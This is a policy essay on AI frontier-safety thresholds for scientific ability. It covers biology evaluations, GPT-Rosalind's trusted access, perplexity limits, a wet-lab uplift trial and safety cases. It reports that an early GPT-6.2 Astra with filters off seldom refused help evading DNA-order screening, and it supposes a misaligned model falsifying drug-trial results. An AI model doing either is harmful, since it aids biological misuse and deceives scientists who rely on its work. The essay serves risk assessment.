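EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent and program a new computational method for predicting something in biology, such as how stable a protein is, what an enzyme does, or which bacteria a virus can infect. OpenAI measures how accurately the method predicts results the model has not seen, and grades the method's novelty separately. Both grades are necessary because a model could predict accurately by copying a standard method, or devise a highly original method that does not work.

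OpenAI tests creativity because an inventive model might suggest dangerous lines of research that nobody had foreseen. Filters and most safety tests depend on a list of known dangers, and a creative model could lead its user to one not on the list. The argument would apply equally well to chemistry or physics, but OpenAI makes it about biology, where it already tracks a severe danger.

These tests also cover some of what OpenAI's five tests of AI research skill leave out. EUREKA-Bench has a fixed goal, as OpenAI's tests do, but gives credit for an original approach to it. Bio-Probe comes closer to testing the judgement a scientist needs when deciding what to work on.

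Turner's account includes no scores for either test, but other evidence suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at using existing biology than at inventing dangerous new ideas. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, describes its independent tests of the model in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). In one, the model had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers about them. A version without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task, and sometimes did better than the published tool. On a test of virology knowledge, Astra scored about 61%, compared with 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio nevertheless found no "distinct step change" from earlier models. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own results similarly, with slightly lower scores on the tests for its High threshold in biology and slightly higher scores on the tests for Critical.

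The two pandemic scientists OpenAI invited to look for dangerous ideas reported "weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". They found that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats, even without its usual safeguards. But OpenAI had told them to use short, open-ended requests to imitate someone without specialist knowledge. The team in Anthropic's definition has millions of dollars and staff with doctorates, and would ask much better questions. The finding is therefore reassuring about amateurs, but it is weak evidence about the groups most likely to develop a novel weapon.

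Researchers also have to test their ideas. In another exploratory test, by Sequitur Research, Astra had to carry out a simulated laboratory project that would take several weeks in reality. Astra had to plan experiments that altered the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no help after the start. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for a worrying result.

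OpenAI has set such thresholds for narrower skills. In one test, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had to pick the one protein out of five similar ones that would attach to a given target. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and OpenAI proposed 50% as the level for concern, reasoning that errors compound over a long project. If a project needed three such choices in a row, guessing would get all of them right once in 125 attempts, whereas a model at the 50% level would do so once in eight. In a second test, the model had to design DNA sequences, and the level for concern was beating a free design program 80% of the time. The model did much worse.

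These lines show that a company can quantify some research skills outside AI. They are specific to biology, and OpenAI chose them because those skills could help someone design a more harmful organism or toxin.

### GPT-Rosalind and trusted access

GPT-Rosalind is the clearest example of a company restricting who can use a model for science. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026) covers the latest version, which OpenAI tested on medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied life-science research. The model's safeguards include "trust-based access", which means OpenAI checks who people are and what they want the model for before deciding whether they can use it.

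OpenAI has widened access to GPT-Rosalind. In May, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access for vetted developers and US government partners working on defence against biological threats. In September, *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* announced that the model had left its trial phase and was available to eligible organisations worldwide, which would also receive later versions. In October, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible university laboratories.

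In June, OpenAI described in detail its conditions for access to GPT-Rosalind-5.5. An organisation had to show that it was doing legitimate research with a public benefit, had strong oversight and could control access to the model. OpenAI also checked that applicants outside government were genuine businesses. Approved customers had to limit the model to staff who needed it, take precautions against malicious insiders and remove people's access when they no longer needed it. OpenAI monitored for signs of misuse and could revoke access. These terms date from the trial phase, and OpenAI may have changed some of them for GPT-Rosalind-6.

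The danger behind the conditions is biological weapons. It might seem that OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind because it is better at biology than the general models, but a comparison of the June version with GPT-5.5 suggests a different explanation:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating for biology and chemistry | High | High |
| Users | Broad | Approved organisations only |
| Advanced biology questions | Refuses some | Answers most, but refuses malicious requests for help with weapons |
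| Automatic blocking of dangerous answers | Yes | No |
| Rating for AI self-improvement | Below High | Relies on GPT-5.5's rating |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 reached the same threshold. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 widely with filters. It restricted access to the specialised GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which lacks most of those filters, and describes vetting as that model's primary safeguard. OpenAI also expected a more expensive version of GPT-5.5 to do better than GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on some weapons-related tests. The restriction therefore has more to do with the missing filters than with extra scientific ability.

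The distinction matters more as general models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that its general GPT-6 models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, OpenAI found evidence that the designs attached to five different targets. If OpenAI restricted models simply for being skilled at biology, it would have had to consider vetting the users of its main products too.

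Vetting has its own weaknesses. An approved laboratory can employ a dangerous person, and a model that answers advanced questions by default gives that person more help than a filtered one would. SecureBio points out that companies may switch off filters for trusted users, which makes the model's own refusals an important protection. With the filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. OpenAI corrected this after SecureBio reported it.

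Outsiders may also know less about these arrangements than about ordinary releases. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* warns that tests of biological risk have mostly covered standard public access and have covered trusted-access programmes less consistently. This gap is serious because approved users get the model with the fewest restrictions.

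### Scientific skill without a listed hazard

Google DeepMind has no equivalent of Anthropic's "key domains". Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) treats scientific understanding, like agency, tool use and reasoning, as a cross-cutting ability to assess, and sets no threshold for any of them. Google DeepMind also describes AI research skill as a cross-cutting source of risk but does set thresholds for it, so breadth alone cannot explain why scientific understanding has none. The company says it continues to look for other areas of severe risk and could add one.

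When Google DeepMind updates a released model, it looks at general benchmarks, among other things, to see whether the model has become much more capable. If the improvement might undermine the company's earlier reasons for considering the model safe, it repeats the full assessment. A large gain in scientific skill could therefore prompt a search for other dangers, but would not by itself require safeguards.

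A hypothetical model shows how far each framework extends. It makes research on battery materials ten times as fast but is mediocre at AI research, hacking, manipulation and anything to do with weapons. Google DeepMind would have to consider it acceptable for release, because under its rules any model below every listed threshold is acceptable. OpenAI would reach the same result, because the model would fall below High in all three areas OpenAI rates.

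It is less clear whether the model would cross Anthropic's threshold. Energy is one of Anthropic's key domains, so the model might well fit the threshold's general description. But it would meet neither of Anthropic's tests, because it could not replace the company's AI researchers and would not speed up AI progress. Anthropic would have to go beyond these tests to treat the threshold as crossed, and its planned safeguards would then mostly concern AI development.

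In practice, the companies are making general scientific help easier to get. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced on its company news page *Science* that it would offer 200,000 researchers around the world free access to its frontier models.

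## Which parts of the design would work for general scientific ability

A company that wanted a threshold for general scientific ability could borrow five things from the AI research threshold: an account of how the ability leads to harm, a description of the level that counts, a way to measure it, security for the model's weights, and conditions on use. The idea of a safety case transfers best. Measurement is the hardest part to transfer, because the current methods depend on the developer being an expert in the field it is measuring.

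### The path to harm

Skill at AI research is dangerous largely because a model that has it can help build models that are even better at AI research. Most sciences lack this feedback loop. A model that makes battery research ten times as fast brings ten years' progress in the first year and, other things being equal, ten more in the second. The pace does not keep rising, because better batteries do not speed up battery research. A few fields, such as chip design and energy supply, do feed back into AI, but only after someone has built a factory or a power station.

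A single jump could still be dangerous. If a country made ten years' progress in missile design in one year, its neighbours' defences might become obsolete before the neighbours could replace them. The same jump in the study of ancient pottery would threaten nobody, so the company has to know which field has sped up.

The people best placed to cause harm would also be different for general scientific ability. An AI developer is usually the heaviest user of its own model for AI research, but it does not run a missile programme or a chemical plant, whereas its customers might. A misaligned model could still do damage, for example by falsifying the results of a drug trial, but this would happen in a customer's laboratory, so the developer's logs of its own AI research would not record it.

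A general threshold might give early warning of several dangers at once, because the skills it would test, such as forming a hypothesis, planning an experiment and interpreting the result, are as useful for nerve agents as for vaccines. Amazon's AI research threshold already links research ability to other dangers. As *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) quotes it, the threshold covers full automation of work on models that pose severe risks, and its examples are faster development of enhanced weapons and of hacking methods.

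A general threshold might also catch dangers that nobody has listed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects the company's coming models to have "further transformative capabilities", but does not know what they will be and warns that "we may not be testing for them today". OpenAI tests inventiveness in biology for a similar reason. Developers also tend to add hazards to their lists late. Google DeepMind, for example, added harmful manipulation 16 months after publishing its first framework.

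Companies already have thresholds for the worst dangers that scientific ability could contribute to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows that Amazon covers weapons, hacking and AI research separately. OpenAI did the same when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra. A general threshold would therefore add protection only against dangers that these thresholds omit or that their tests fail to detect, and nobody can say how many of those there are.

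### Two tests applied to mathematics

AI has become very good at mathematics, a field with little direct hazard. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. In November 2026, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Mowshowitz noted the announcement that month of a proof made with Anthropic's Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but had not yet examined it.

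A substitution test for mathematics, based on Anthropic's threshold, would require a model to do the work of a large, first-rate research team. A system that proves what generations of experts could not has arguably met that standard for finding proofs. But mathematicians also decide which questions matter and invent the concepts that later proofs rely on. Solving a famous open problem is weak evidence of those skills, because the goal was already set. It would therefore be unclear whether the system met Anthropic's requirement to substitute "fully" for the team. OpenAI's High threshold, adapted to mathematics, would leave much less doubt, because the model would only have to help each researcher as much as a mid-career assistant would.

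A test based on the rate of progress needs something to count. Suppose mathematicians agreed on a list of 200 important open problems, and went from solving four a year to solving 20 a year with AI. Progress would then be five times as fast, enough to pass Anthropic's test of a doubling and to match OpenAI's test of a fivefold increase.

Counting the problems on a list that models have solved would in some ways be easier than measuring the pace of AI research. A computer can check the results, the record of what people achieved without AI goes back centuries, and researchers can often find out how much of a proof came from a model. The count would still be crude, because models may quickly solve the problems that suit them and then get stuck, and the list would run out within ten years in any case.

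So AI could plausibly pass both tests in mathematics, and a company that applied the AI research safeguards would then have to defend a theorem prover against foreign intelligence services. That would be a strange use of its security staff, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would not produce a weapon or by itself break a code.

Anthropic's limit to "key domains", which it picks for their effect on international security, would remove most of this false alarm, because mathematics as a whole probably falls outside them. Factoring is an exception, since a fast way of factoring large numbers would break much of the encryption that protects banks and governments. Anthropic could name code-breaking as a key domain, but only because its importance is already well known. The limit would therefore give up the main attraction of a general threshold, which is that it also covers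 branches whose importance nobody has noticed yet.

A company could instead treat a breakthrough in mathematics as a reason to repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities in other fields. A model that suddenly proves a theorem nobody else could has probably become better at long chains of reasoning, which are also useful in hacking and in designing molecules. Repeating the tests would be far less burdensome than restricting access to the model.

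### A single measure for all of science

To apply a threshold to science in general, a company would need some way of measuring ability across fields. The most developed proposal for a general measure is Pachocki's. A language model first learns by predicting the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. Its log-perplexity is its average surprise at the tokens that actually come next:

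log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to each one. A lower value means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, because e^0.7 is roughly 2. Pachocki expects the unknown new abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's scale. He proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross any of them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

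This measure is attractive because nobody has to foresee a hazard to calculate it, but it misses too much to work for science. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, likes it as a research tool, but points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems. A company could therefore turn a model that is mediocre at science into an excellent one without changing its score.

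*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published figures also come from text in its own codebase. These figures measure how well a model predicts OpenAI's code, which is at best indirect evidence about chemistry.

Comparing companies is even harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split words into many more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose a word contains 1.4 units of surprise. A model that reads it as two tokens scores 0.7 per token, while one that reads it as three scores about 0.47, although both predict the word equally well. Measuring surprise per character would remove this distortion, but developers could still distort the measure deliberately. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*,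 suggest that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was.

A general limit might also leave little time to respond. Cotra and Denain report that log-perplexity on OpenAI's data fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken 11 months at the old pace but would take less than seven weeks at the new one.

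"Seven times as fast" also has no clear meaning for ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no sound scale on which one more unit always represents the same improvement, as one more degree does for temperature. Suppose a model scores 10, its successor 20 and the next one 40. The gains are 10 and then 20, so the rate of progress seems to have doubled. If an analyst plots the logarithm of the same scores, the two gains are equal and progress seems steady.

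Lewis's objection applies to AI research too, but Anthropic can at least use effective compute as a proxy for progress there. Medicine as a whole has no comparable measure, since twice as many papers, patents or approved drugs would not mean twice as much progress. A rate test could work in a narrow field with an obvious physical measure, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram, but it would not be meaningful for science as a whole.

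A substitution test needs no such scale, since it only requires someone to judge whether a model can do a particular job. It would still have to specify the job, and models do not improve evenly. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on virology questions and did modestly better on questions about human pathogens, but did worse on molecular biology and highly specialised biology. If the better model varies from test to test within one science, a single rating for all the sciences would hide many such differences. It could distinguish a model from one built two years earlier, but it would be poor at identifying when a model crosses a threshold.

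Google DeepMind uses its own pace of work as evidence about AI research, but a developer's pace would be weak evidence in most other sciences. Drug companies, universities and weapons laboratories would try much harder than an AI company to speed up their own work, so a developer that saw no acceleration in its own chemistry would learn very little about whether its model could speed up theirs.

### What happened in a real laboratory

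Measuring a model's effect on other people's research requires a trial with human participants, preferably in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind so far. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received instructions for the experiments, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

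The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without, though chance could explain that gap. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success slightly less likely or much more likely.

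The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that are hard to put into words.

Novices gained much more when they worked only on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure, a 4.16-fold improvement, is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose by a slightly smaller factor. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from the contrast that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical work.

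Hong and colleagues' results therefore support the view that laboratory work slows misuse, but the trial is weaker evidence than its size suggests. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also tested models from mid-2025. Newer models know more biology, but lack of knowledge may not have been the obstacle. According to a METR (2026) post by one of the trial's organisers, OpenAI's o3 was already beating 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

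The choice of participants matters most for a threshold on scientific ability. Novices mainly lack practical skill, which chatbots teach badly, whereas a trained team has that skill but may lack ideas, which a model could supply. The trial provides no direct evidence about trained teams, and the organiser expects trials with them to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success is hard to define when the research is new.

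The need for experiments also limits AI systems that work as scientists themselves. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests such systems in simulated copies of real laboratories. On 33 tasks that could not be solved from the supplied data, two models that were not allowed any experiments passed none. For 28 of those tasks, at least one model passed when it could request experiments. A model that can order experiments from an automated laboratory would not need a person with laboratory skills. It may then be better to put checks on the laboratories that accept such orders than on the model.

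Laboratory trials are affordable but slow. The one by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The organiser proposes about two trials a year to check whether quicker tests are still reliable. If companies wanted two a year in each of ten sciences, they would cost $38 million at the same rate, which the industry could easily pay, though it would be harder to find 20 capable teams.

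Even a clear result would need interpretation, because laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a repeat of the trial showed a fivefold benefit from AI, forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely.

### Security when theft is a small part of the danger

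Security measures work the same way whatever a model is good at, but the amount of risk they remove depends on how much of it comes from theft. Suppose that a model poses ten units of risk and that better security blocks 90% of thefts. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Mostly theft | Mostly ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from theft | 8 | 1 |
| Risk from everything else | 2 | 9 |
| Risk removed by security | 7.2 | 0.9 |
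| Risk remaining | 2.8 | 9.1 |
| Reduction | 72% | 9% |

The same security, at the same cost, is eight times as effective in one case as in the other. General scientific ability is probably closer to the right-hand column, because a company that sells scientific help offers the ability to anyone who pays. A hostile chemist can open an account and doesn't need to steal anything.

For scientific ability, security does little on its own but is useful once the company restricts its customers, because theft then makes up a larger share of the remaining risk. Suppose that all nine units of other risk in the right-hand column come from customers, and that filters and identity checks remove 90% of them. That leaves 0.9 units from customers, so the one unit from theft is more than half of the remaining risk. Adding security would then cut the total from 1.9 units to 1.

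Security has the advantage of burdening few scientists. A university group that uses a model through a website would notice no difference if the developer isolated the weights. It would affect researchers who need to run a model on their own computers, perhaps because they handle patients' records, and those who want to study or modify the weights. These researchers need access to the weights, which a developer cannot both publish and protect from theft. A general threshold might cover every leading model, so they could be unable to use the best ones for this work unless the developer made exceptions, as Google DeepMind already allows itself to do.

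### Conditions on use

A safety case adapts to new fields more easily than a fixed list of safeguards because developers can decide what to argue after they have examined the model. Anthropic says it asks developers for strong arguments instead of prescribing measures because it cannot yet say in detail which tests or safeguards will be needed. This uncertainty is even greater for science in general, where the company may not know which field to worry about.

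The drawback of this flexibility is that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment looks like, as Anthropic admits. Larsen and colleagues consider a promise to write a viable safety case easier to game than a limit on perplexity, which at least involves a definite number. A case about unlisted dangers would be especially easy to write badly, since nobody can prove that a model has no dangerous use. A developer could at most show that competent people had searched for such uses, and report who they were, how long they had, whether they used the model without its filters, and what they found.

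Other conditions suit only particular fields. A filter for scientific questions in general would block much of what universities do. Vetting would also be hard to extend to science in general. OpenAI can check the organisations that use GPT-Rosalind, but it is offering 200,000 researchers free access to its frontier models, and spending an hour checking each of them would take about 100 staff a full year.

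Safeguards also take time to build. The trial organiser writing for METR estimates that recent filters for weapons requests took teams of engineers months, and advises companies to develop them before a trial shows that they are needed. A company can do this for biology, but not for a danger it has yet to discover, so a general threshold would often leave a delay between finding a problem and fixing it. The organiser thinks a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if the developer can tighten the model's safeguards later, but not if it cannot withdraw the release.

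### Three versions compared

A company could build a threshold for scientific ability in at least three ways. It could require only better security. It could limit the threshold to hazardous fields and attach firm restrictions there. Or it could set a general threshold that triggers a safety case but no fixed restriction. The table applies each version to the same cases:

| Case | Security only | Hazardous fields only | General threshold with a safety case |
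|---|---|---|---|
| Model that proves famous theorems | Better protection of the weights | No effect, except perhaps for code-breaking | Probably a short case |
| Model that speeds up battery research tenfold | Better protection of the weights | Depends on whether the company lists energy | A case about who would gain from the batteries |
| Model that can replace a rare weapons specialist | Customers can still use it | Filters, vetting and strong security | A case that should lead to similar restrictions |
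| Model with a danger nobody listed | Protection from thieves only | Missed | Found if the reviewers search well |
| Effect on ordinary scientists | Little, unless they need the weights | Large in a few fields | Little, unless the review finds a danger |

A threshold that requires only security would be the easiest version to audit, but the least useful if most of the danger comes from customers. It might also change nothing in practice, because the leading models already need strong security due to their hacking and biology skills.

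A threshold that covers a list of hazardous fields offers the best protection against known dangers. The company can describe the attacker, design tests with specialists and prepare filters in advance, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done for biological weapons. The restrictions mainly affect people working in those fields. This kind of threshold fails when the list is wrong, and a company has a commercial reason to keep the list short.

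The general threshold with a safety case makes the best use of a crude measure. If crossing the threshold stopped all development, a false alarm would be very expensive, and the company would need a far better measure than perplexity or a set of science benchmarks. If crossing it only starts a review, the company can tolerate frequent false alarms. Suppose ten specialists spend a month on each review and nine reviews in ten find nothing. Finding one unlisted danger then takes 100 person-months, which is a small amount of work for a leading AI company if the danger is serious.

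Pachocki's proposal includes something close to this version. He wants developers to have agreed on how to evaluate the coming models, and to have tested safety cases for them, by the time anyone first uses them. He also proposes common limits, which go further and would halt progress at a set point. Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple limit of this kind, in which developers train no model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They thought it would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI down. A hard limit on scientific ability would delay cancer research as much as weapons research.

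The best design is probably a combination of firm restrictions in the hazardous fields and a general safety case to find hazards that the list of fields misses. Its weak point is that reviewers who repeatedly find nothing will come to expect nothing, and a developer's own staff will also want to release the model. Anthropic thinks that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make such safety arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. It adds that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so reviewers would not have to start again with every release. During the review, the developer could let a few trusted scientists try the model, much as Google DeepMind can already give a small group of testers access before it completes a full assessment.
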